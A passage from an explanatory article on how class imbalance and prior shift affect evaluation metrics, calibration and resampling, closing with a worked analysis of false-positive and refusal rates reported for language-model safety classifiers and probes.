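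EM works best after a calibration step that includes a separate constant for each class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose LEIP, which requires weaker calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction for the running class shares and adding the resulting label to the count. On CIFAR-10 with moderate shifts, 2,500 validation cases and class-specific calibration, LEIP's mean squared error was less than half that of EM.

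LEIP relies on confident predictions being almost always right, which is a strong assumption for a rare class. In the worked example, every prediction has the same confidence, and counting the predicted labels gives a prevalence of 10.8%. Correcting for that prevalence changes none of the labels, so the estimate would stay at 10.8%.

Zhang and colleagues found that correcting predictions for a heavily shifted class mix slightly raised accuracy but lowered average recall across classes. They take this as a sign that better ways of adapting classifiers are needed. However, when all errors are equally bad, choosing the most probable class ought to reduce recall on rare classes. If missing a rare class is worse than other errors, the remedy is to change the decision threshold.

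A model that has not been trained on the task has no training prevalence to correct from. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to options the user defines. In place of the training prevalence, they used the model's implicit prior, which is its average prediction on a set of unlabelled cases, and then applied EM. For the zero-shot models in the study, this average was close to the true class shares on a customer-request dataset but differed from them by 17 to 38 percentage points on financial news.

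The correction reduced Jev's calibration error under simulated shifts by 2.7 percentage points on the financial data and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where its calibration was worst before correction. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three. Iqbal and colleagues caution that a matching average does not make individual probabilities correct, so EM is not guaranteed to find the true class shares here. Recalibrating on labelled cases reduced the error much further.

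## Which metrics change with the class mix

Some metrics depend on how common positives are in the test set, so a model's scores can change even when the model and its threshold stay the same. In the worked example, the model trained on balanced data has a precision of 0.90 on a balanced test set and 0.083 on a test set with the natural prevalence of 1%. Its recall is 0.90 on both test sets.

### Metrics computed within each class

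The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the model flags. If S is a case's score and t is the threshold, then

recall = P(S ≥ t | positive) and FPR = P(S ≥ t | negative).

A classifier's score depends only on the input, and prior shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. The distribution of scores within each class therefore stays the same, and so do recall and the false positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold. Specificity is 1 − FPR, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so prior shift doesn't change them either.

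AUROC compares the score of a random positive with that of a random negative. It depends only on the score distribution within each class, so prior shift, which changes only how common the classes are, does not affect it.

### Metrics that combine the classes

Precision depends on the number of flagged cases from both classes. Among N cases, the model flags πN × TPR positives, where TPR (true positive rate) is another name for recall, and (1 − π)N × FPR negatives. Dividing the flagged positives by all flagged cases gives

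precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

The table shows how the balanced model, with its threshold of 0.5, performs at four prevalences. Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC).

| Metric | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, specificity, balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
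| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average precision | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

To reach a precision of 0.50 at 1% prevalence with the same recall, the model would need an FPR of 0.9% instead of 10%.

Accuracy equals π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity. It is constant here only because recall and specificity are both 0.90, and the uncorrected model's log loss and Brier score are constant for a similar reason. If the signal appeared in 95% of positives and 20% of negatives, accuracy would fall from 0.875 on balanced data to 0.80 at 1% prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares a test set of 10 positives and 10 negatives with one of 5 positives and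 15 negatives. Accuracy was 0.6 on both, while precision fell from 0.6 to 0.33. Saito and Rehmsmeier took this as a failure of accuracy to reveal poor performance, but accuracy stayed the same only because recall and specificity were both 0.6.

Differences in prevalence can also distort comparisons between groups. Flores and colleagues compared predictions of hospital death for African American and Caucasian patients in intensive care. They attributed the difference in accuracy entirely to different death rates, because at equal death rates the model performed consistently worse for African American patients. The sample was too small to generalise from.

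An F1 score means little without the prevalence. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, 0.18 at 10% prevalence and 0.02 at 1%. A score of 0.64 is therefore worse than flagging every case when the data are balanced, but much better when prevalence is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria: whether the true probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure is purely statistical or, if not, weighs the costs of errors properly. Only F1 met neither criterion.

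The Matthews correlation coefficient also depends on prevalence. It falls from 0.80 to 0.08 in the table, although *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) says it is generally regarded as more robust to imbalance than many metrics.

A metric that does not change with prevalence can still be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software that detects early signs of oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness because a low FPR can still produce too many false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, the worked example has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but 999 of every 1,008 flagged cases are negative.

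### When recall, specificity and AUROC do change

The proof assumes a fixed threshold. If a developer raises the threshold because positives are rarer in a new population, recall falls and specificity rises.

It also assumes that the kind of cases within each class stays the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding or removing random negatives left AUROC unchanged but greatly changed average precision. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and average precision stayed the same.

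If a developer adds 9,900 easy negatives, none with the signal, to the natural test set in the worked example, the FPR falls from 10% to 5% and AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.925. Precision stays at 0.083 because the model flags none of the new cases. Using healthy volunteers as the negatives in a medical test set, instead of patients with similar symptoms, can have the same effect. Balancing a test set with SMOTE can also change AUROC, because synthetic positives differ from real ones.

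Prevalence can also rise because a cause of the outcome becomes more common. Flores and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a disease produces the signs that the model uses, from forecasting, where the inputs influence a later outcome. Suppose the signal is a risk factor, and the share of people who have it rises from 10.8% to 50%, while the risk in each group, with and without the signal, doesn't change. Prevalence rises from 1% to 4.2%, recall from 0.90 to 0.99 and the FPR from 10% to 48%. AUROC falls to 0.75. Precision is the risk among people with the signal, so it stays at 0.083.

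With more than two classes, the negatives for one class are a mixture of all the others. A different mixture can change the class's FPR and AUROC even if the cases within every class stay the same.

### Why a balanced test set can hide miscalibration

A calibration plot shows the observed share of positives at each predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. On a balanced test set, the balanced model's outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 match the observed shares, so it has a calibration intercept of 0, a calibration slope of 1 and an expected calibration error of 0.

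On natural data, the observed shares are 8.3% and 0.11%, the intercept is −4.595, and the calibration error is 0.18. The plot on balanced data was correct, but only for a population in which half the cases are positive. Conversely, a model whose probabilities are correct for natural data would look badly miscalibrated on a balanced test set, with an intercept of +4.595.

The calibration slope is 1 on both test sets. Prior shift adds a constant to the true log-odds. If the true log-odds are a linear function of the predicted log-odds, this changes the intercept but not the slope. A slope near 1 is therefore not evidence that a model's probabilities are right for the class prevalence it will meet in use.

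Calibration error computed from confidence in the predicted class can fail to reveal the problem even on natural data. It is 0 for the balanced model, which is 90% confident and 90% accurate. In other cases, it changes with the class mix. When Iqbal and colleagues resampled a financial-news test set to new class shares, this error grew by 1.7 percentage points more for Jev than for a fine-tuned classifier.

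### The dispute over AUROC and precision–recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR at every threshold, and a precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Random ranking gives an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5 on any data, but an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) equal to the prevalence. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for precision–recall curves on imbalanced data, which is that the FPR divides false alarms by the total number of negatives, so it can be low even when there are many false alarms.

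Saito and Rehmsmeier supported this argument with simulations of 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve, a classifier found 500 positives in both datasets, but it also produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so its precision was about 75% in the first and 25% in the second. They also showed that two classifiers can both have an AUROC of 0.8 even though one ranks far more positives near the top.

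Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) compared tools that search for microRNA genes on a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had a higher AUROC than MiRFinder (0.886 against 0.772) but a lower AUPRC (0.054 against 0.106).

The two signals compared in the section on early stopping show how such reversals arise. The broad signal comes from the worked example, and the narrow signal appears in 60% of positives and 0.5% of negatives.

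| Metric | Broad signal | Narrow signal |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at any prevalence | **0.90** | 0.80 |
| Average precision at 50% prevalence | **0.86** | 0.80 |
| Average precision at 1% prevalence | 0.076 | **0.33** |

At 1% prevalence, average precision is much higher for the narrow signal than for the broad one, because the narrow signal causes few false alarms. On a balanced test set, average precision is higher for the broad signal, as is AUROC. A developer who chooses average precision because positives are rare, but calculates it on balanced data, can therefore select the wrong model for data with rare positives.

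Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve does not hide poor performance, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from recall and the FPR. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as the class mix went from balanced to one positive per 99 negatives, while AUPRC changed greatly. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not make results comparable across prevalences, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve.

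For users who care mainly about the highest scores, Richardson and colleagues suggest the area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of 10%. This measure distinguished Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers and did not depend on prevalence. However, 10% is a loose limit when positives are rare. In an example from Richardson and colleagues, a researcher can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. If almost all of them are negatives, an FPR of 10% means about 10,000 false positives, 100 times the number the researcher can test.

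McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, identified how the two areas weight errors. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen positive, then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR, and

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged).

Precision divides by the number of cases the model flags, so a false alarm counts more when the model flags few. Take a ranked list of ten positives and 990 negatives, with a negative first and a positive second. Swapping them raises AUROC by 0.0001 and average precision by 0.05. If the tenth positive is at rank 100, just below a negative, swapping those two also raises AUROC by 0.0001 but raises average precision by only 0.0001.

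The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore depends on which part of the ranking matters, and class imbalance alone is not enough to decide it. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend AUROC when the application is unknown or when missed positives are especially harmful. However, AUROC gives no extra weight to the low-scoring positives that a screening programme might miss.

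Optimising for AUPRC can create a fairness problem between groups with different prevalences. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, repeatedly adjusting the ranking to raise AUPRC mainly improved ranking in the group with more positives, and in one version it made ranking in the other group worse. Adjusting it to raise AUROC helped both groups about equally. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the difference grew.

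McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that did not make the claim.

The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC continued in 2025 and 2026. In the final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. They object to AUPRC because it depends on prevalence and does not directly account for true negatives. They also reject partial ROC areas because the lowest acceptable recall or specificity depends on the prevalence and on the other error rate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on medical imaging, instead favors AUPRC at low prevalence and warns that AUROC can be misleadingly high.

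*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) examines a model for predicting dialysis in 17,018 patients hospitalised with COVID-19, of whom 9.5% needed it. The model had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was 0.372 and its precision 0.539. This is good evidence against reporting AUROC alone. Much of the low recall came from the threshold, however, since lowering it to 0.1 raised recall to 0.837 with a precision of 0.400. Random ranking would give a flat precision–recall curve at the prevalence of 9.5%, and a precision of 0.400 is more than four times that, so the paper is wrong to treat a curve near the diagonal as close to random.

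They also criticise AUROC for barely changing when rebalancing made the model's error rates more even across the two classes. For predicting death, one undersampling method reduced the gap between recall and specificity from 0.230 to 0.043, while AUROC went from 0.945 to 0.941. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.2 reduces the gap to about 0.02 without rebalancing. AUROC should not change in that case, because moving the threshold leaves the ranking the same.

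In some applications, the share of detections that are false must stay below a limit. For these, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas and instead measures the highest recall possible within the limit. At 1% prevalence and a limit of 50%, the narrow signal achieves a recall of 0.60, while the broad signal cannot meet the limit.

Reporting AUROC and AUPRC together is useful if the prevalence is reported with the AUPRC. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does this, using AUROC to compare outcomes of different prevalence and average precision to measure how well the model concentrates true cases among its highest scores.

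### Net benefit

Neither area includes the cost of an error. Net benefit does, by making each false alarm cost t/(1 − t) as much as a true positive is worth, where t is the probability threshold for acting. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues define it,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases.

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. A model is useful at a given threshold only if it does better than both treating nobody and treating everybody.

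The next table shows net benefit multiplied by 10,000, which is the number of true positives minus the penalty for false alarms in 10,000 cases from the original distribution. The columns marked "corrected" use outputs that prior correction has adjusted to 1% prevalence.

| Threshold | Broad signal, corrected | Broad signal, uncorrected | Narrow signal, corrected | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
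| 2% | **70** | −102 | 59 | −102 |
| 5% | 38 | −421 | **57** | −421 |
| 20% | 0 | −158 | **48** | −2,375 |

The broad signal is better when finding one positive is worth more than about 31 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below 3.1%. The narrow signal is better at thresholds above 3.1%. AUROC and average precision each give one signal a higher score regardless of how many false alarms a positive is worth.

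Net benefit also penalises miscalibration. At thresholds of 2% and 5%, the uncorrected model selects everybody for treatment because even its lower output, 0.1, is above both thresholds. At 20%, the uncorrected model selects everyone with the signal, while the corrected model correctly selects nobody because their risk is only 8.3%.

The test set still needs the right class mix, because

net benefit = π TPR − (1 − π) FPR × t/(1 − t).

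At a threshold of 5%, the uncorrected model has a net benefit of 0.474 on balanced data, close to the maximum of 0.5, but −0.042 on natural data.

People disagree about how to weigh false positives against false negatives, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians gave a range of 5% to 40%. At a threshold of 5%, clinicians accept up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40% they accept up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

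At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman extensive surgery. That difference is equivalent to about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women. In the ADNEX study 49% of the tumours were malignant, so operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy. If only 10% were malignant and the model's recall and FPR stayed the same, its net benefit would fall to 0.060, and the net benefit of operating on everyone would fall to 0. The model's advantage would then grow to the equivalent of about 60 true positives per 1,000 women, even though its precision would fall from 72% to 23%.

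## Reporting performance on the original distribution

In the worked example, a clinic gets 108 alarms for every 1,000 patients, and only 9 of them are right. With a balanced test set, the estimate would be 500 alarms per 1,000 patients, 450 of them right. Staff need the first pair of figures to plan follow-up appointments and judge how seriously to take an alarm.

Precision, alarm volume and calibration depend on prevalence, so figures meant for users must be measured on data with the users' class mix or be converted to it. This applies however the developer trained the model, so training on balanced classes doesn't justify testing on them. If *Tipping the Balance* had also balanced its test data, it would have hidden most of the overestimated risks.

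### Objections to natural test sets

Prevalence differs between hospitals, so a test set with one hospital's class mix may not represent another's patients. About 20% of the ovarian tumours in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' data were malignant, compared with 49% in the ADNEX study. At the lower prevalence, ADNEX's precision would be 40% instead of 72%, even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

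Precision depends on prevalence, so a single figure does not apply to every hospital. Testing on balanced data does not solve this, since few hospitals have a prevalence of 50%. A developer can report recall and FPR, along with precision at several prevalences. In the worked example, precision is 4% at a prevalence of 0.5%, 8% at 1% and 16% at 2%. This conversion assumes prior shift. A specialist hospital may also receive harder cases within each class, in which case it needs its own test data.

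Positives may also be too scarce for a natural sample to measure recall precisely. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 cases contains about 10 positives. If the model finds nine of them, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for recall runs from 56% to almost 100%. If the developer adds positives until there are 100, and the model finds 90, the interval narrows to 82–95%. Adding positives to a test set is a sensible way to measure recall if they resemble the positives in the population. Positives that an earlier version of the model flagged will be unusually easy to detect, so recall will look too high.

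Another reason image benchmarks with many classes use balanced test sets is to make each class count equally. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If its test set kept 100 images in the most common class but had the 100-to-1 imbalance that researchers often impose on its training set, the rarest class would have one image, and its measured recall could only be 0% or 100%. If the goal is to recognise every class equally well, average recall across classes is the right measure, and a test set with equal numbers of images per class estimates it efficiently.

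Average accuracy on a balanced test set does not measure how well a model performs in everyday use. Suppose three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of natural images, and a model recognises 95%, 70% and 40% of them respectively. Its accuracy is 68% on a balanced test set and 92% on natural images. If it also mistakes 2% of images in the most common class for the rarest, its precision on the rarest class is at most 95% on the balanced test set and at most 18% on natural images.

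### Claims a balanced test can support

| Claim | Is a balanced test enough? |
|---|---|
| The model finds 90% of positives | Yes, if the test positives are typical |
| It flags 0.1% of negatives | Yes, if the test negatives are typical and there are enough of them |
| Model A has a higher AUROC than model B | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Half of the alarms are right | No, this also needs the prevalence |
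| Staff will receive 40 alarms a day | No, this needs the prevalence and the number of cases per day |
| A predicted risk of 8% means 8% | No, this needs a natural sample or reweighted test data |
| Model A leads to better decisions than model B | Only if A has both higher recall and a lower FPR; otherwise the answer depends on prevalence and costs |

### Reweighting an enriched test set

A developer with an enriched test set can estimate performance in a target population with prevalence π by weighting the cases. If positives make up a share s of the test set, each positive gets a weight of π/s and each negative (1 − π)/(1 − s).

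In the worked example, the test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the model flags 90 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. At a target prevalence of 1%, each positive has a weight of 0.02 and each negative a weight of 1.98, as for log loss, so precision is 1.8/(1.8 + 19.8) = 8.3%. The same weights work for average precision and calibration plots.

Weighting changes the estimate without adding information. The precision estimate of 8.3% depends on only 10 false positives among 100 negatives. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is 4.9% to 17.6%, which corresponds to a precision between 5% and 16%.

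Reweighted precision becomes more sensitive to a few false alarms as positives become rarer in the original distribution. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 positives and raises one false alarm among 1,000 negatives. Its precision on this test set is 99%. Reweighting to a prevalence of 0.1% lowers the estimate to 47%, because each negative then has 100 times the weight of a positive. With no false alarms, the reweighted estimate would be 100%, and with two it would be 31%.

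The 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. With recall fixed at 90%, precision could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 97%. Uncertainty about recall matters much less here, since varying recall across its interval, from 82% to 95%, changes the estimated precision only from 45% to 49%.

### How many negatives to collect

The next table keeps recall at 90% and the observed FPR at 0.1%, and increases the number of negatives.

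| Negatives tested | False alarms | 95% interval for FPR | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 14% to 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% | 33% to 65% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% | 43% to 53% |

The relative width of the interval depends mainly on the number of false alarms. Estimating the FPR to within about 20% of its value takes around 100 false alarms, so a classifier with a lower FPR needs a larger test set, with 100,000 negatives if the rate is 0.1% and a million if it is 0.01%.

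A test with no false alarms has the same limitation. Zero false alarms in 1,000 negatives is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.37%, and so with a precision as low as 20% at this prevalence. The developer would need about 4,100 negatives with no false alarms to support a claim that at least half of the alarms are correct.

Labelling 100,000 cases by hand is expensive, but estimating precision requires labels only for cases the model flags. Among a million natural cases, the model above would raise about 1,900 alarms. Checking a random 200 of them would estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring recall still requires a separate set of known positives, because nobody has checked the unflagged cases.

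### Resampling before the split

Oversampling before splitting the data puts copies of test cases in the training set. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, and the inputs for both classes are random numbers unrelated to the class. A developer oversamples the positives to 9,900, about 99 copies of each, and then puts a random 80% of the cases in the training set. The model gives each test case the label of the closest training case.

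If the developer oversamples before splitting the data, every test positive has identical copies in the training set, so recall is 100%. The training set contains about 7,920 negatives but only 100 distinct positives, so the closest training case to a test negative is a positive only about 1.2% of the time. Accuracy is 99.4%. If the developer splits the data first and oversamples only the training part, recall drops to 1%, the same as the false positive rate, because the features contain no information about the class.

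When the minority class is oversampled before the split, the copies inflate recall and AUROC, and the balanced test set inflates precision. Reweighting to a prevalence of 1% corrects only for the class mix. It lowers precision from 99% to 45%, but the true figure is 1%. SMOTE causes a similar but less exact leak, because its synthetic points lie near real cases instead of duplicating them. Random undersampling before the split creates no copies, so reweighting alone corrects its results.

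In their survey, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it (95% interval 26% to 48%). The estimate comes from the 110 applications they read in full, weighted by how many such papers appeared in each period. AI sessions coded the papers, and a second, blind coding matched the first on 96% of the values for safeguards such as splitting before resampling. The main weakness is that 34 of the 150 sampled papers were unavailable and may differ from the rest.

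Resampling before splitting the data can inflate scores by a large amount. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2021 review of more than 20 studies predicting preterm birth. The studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues also searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for studies that compared resampling before and after the split. They found eight, all of which reported that resampling first inflated the results.

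Card-fraud detection has the same problem. Musayev describes a controlled experiment by Kabane (2024) in which resampling before the split inflated XGBoost's results. Musayev also describes a demonstration in which a minimal network with deliberate leakage reached 99.9% recall. Published F1 scores on the most popular fraud dataset range from about 0.70 to above 0.98. Musayev did not resample the validation or test data and chose thresholds without using the test data. The best model, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.861. That score may still be somewhat optimistic, because Musayev split the transactions at random instead of training on earlier ones and testing on later ones.

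### What published evaluations measure

Intharah and colleagues also audited 71 studies that evaluate SMOTE and related methods on benchmark data. Only 34 made clear that they had resampled just the training data, and none reported a calibration measure. Of the 110 applications, 92 reported accuracy, two assessed calibration and none gave results from deployment. Most of these papers could not have detected overestimated probabilities, the most predictable effect of balanced training.

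The most common measure in the 71 studies was G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and specificity. Rebalancing tends to raise it because G-mean is highest when both rates are high, and balanced training moves the default threshold toward the point where they are equal. In the survey's own benchmark of 636 dataset-model combinations, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of cases on G-mean but in only 49.7% on AUROC. SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636. If a study reports only G-mean, readers cannot tell whether resampling improved the model or just moved its threshold.

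### Safety classifiers for language models

AI companies run classifiers on conversations with their language models to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Such requests are a tiny share of traffic, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

Anthropic built one of these classifiers with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to separate concerning questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. In a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 were harmless.

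Zero false alarms among 80 negatives is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 4.5%. If 0.1% of real conversations were concerning, precision could be as low as 2%. Anthropic thought the result suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. In use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step reviewed several flagged conversations together and identified these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well on real traffic, but the announcement gives no false positive rate for that traffic.

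High accuracy on an enriched test set can also hide a high false-alarm rate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85.2% on 11,909 content-safety cases for a classifier that flagged 54% of the safe ones. The accuracy was high because about 75% of the cases were unsafe and the classifier missed few of those. If 1% of cases were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would be 46% and its precision under 2%.

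#### Rates on real traffic

Measurements on real traffic avoid an artificial class mix. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, tested an earlier system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This increase corresponds to 19 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of queries over a month of production traffic. A sample of 5,000 would have contained only two or three refusals, too few to measure the rate. Out of every million queries, the first of the system's two stages would send about 55,000 to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system would refuse about 500.

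The 0.05% refusal rate includes any harmful queries that the system correctly refused, so it is not a false positive rate. The false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, which it would reach if every refusal were a mistake. Precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is unknown. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, precision could be at most 2%, and if one in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20%.

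Public data can give a rough idea of the refusal rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

#### Ordinary and difficult negatives

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It measures the false positive rate (FPR) separately on ordinary prompts, drawn partly from real traffic, and on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks. The selected probe detected 91.4% of short attack prompts. The table combines that recall with each FPR.

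| Negatives in the test | FPR | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 99% | 12% |
| Hard negatives | 6.71% | 93% | 1.3% |

On harmless conversations with several turns, also chosen to be difficult, the FPR was 11.48%.

Precision would be 93% on a balanced test with hard negatives, but about 12% on real traffic if 0.1% of it were attacks and the rest were ordinary prompts. Reweighting the hard-negative test to 0.1% prevalence gives 1.3%, which is too low by a factor of nine, because the weights correct the proportion of attacks but not the choice of negatives. The developer also needs to know how common hard negatives are in real traffic. If they made up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall FPR would be 0.76%.

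Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks when choosing a threshold by giving the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. At 0.1% prevalence there are 999 negatives for every positive, so one missed attack still counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use only difficult negatives in their headline result. Their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of challenging harmless records of AI agents at work. That 5% limit is 100 times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but we cannot tell from these rates which system would raise fewer false alarms in use, because the systems cover different topics and the harmless records were deliberately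 hard.

Even a dataset described as natural may have an unrealistic class mix. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a classifier of harmful prompts for Taiwan on data with 7.18% positives, which they call the natural distribution. One source was 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot. An automatic screen selected 930 of these, and annotators judged 48 of the 930 harmful. That is 0.23% of the original prompts, although the screen may have missed some harmful ones. Most of the other positives came from a bulletin board or from a language model that rewrote safe prompts.

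Precision depends on the class mix. The improvement Chu and colleagues report implies a false positive rate of about 0.2%. With a recall of 90%, chosen here for illustration, precision would be 97% at their class mix but only about 51% if 0.23% of prompts were harmful.

#### Changes after deployment

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updating the language model a probe reads changed the probe's false positive rate at a fixed threshold, while AUROC changed little. Checking AUROC missed most of the failures, but most were detected by measuring the false positive rate at the deployed threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

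A report of a relative change should also give the absolute rates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks, where the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85%. That could mean a fall from 10% of conversations to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. Users would notice the first change much more than the second.

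### What to report

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, asks researchers who corrected for class imbalance to explain why and how, and to report any recalibration. For a classifier of a rare class in any field, a useful report includes:

- the class mix of the training, validation and test sets, and whether any resampling took place before the split
- the source of the test positives and negatives, including whether the developer chose difficult cases
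- recall and FPR at the threshold in use, with the number of cases behind each and a 95% interval
- precision and the number of alarms per 1,000 or per million cases, at the expected prevalence and at a lower and a higher one
- the calibration intercept, slope and plot for the probabilities that users will receive, on natural or reweighted data
- log loss beside the loss of a constant prediction at the same prevalence
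- AUROC, and the prevalence next to any precision–recall area
- the date of the measurements and the version of the model, with new measurements after each update
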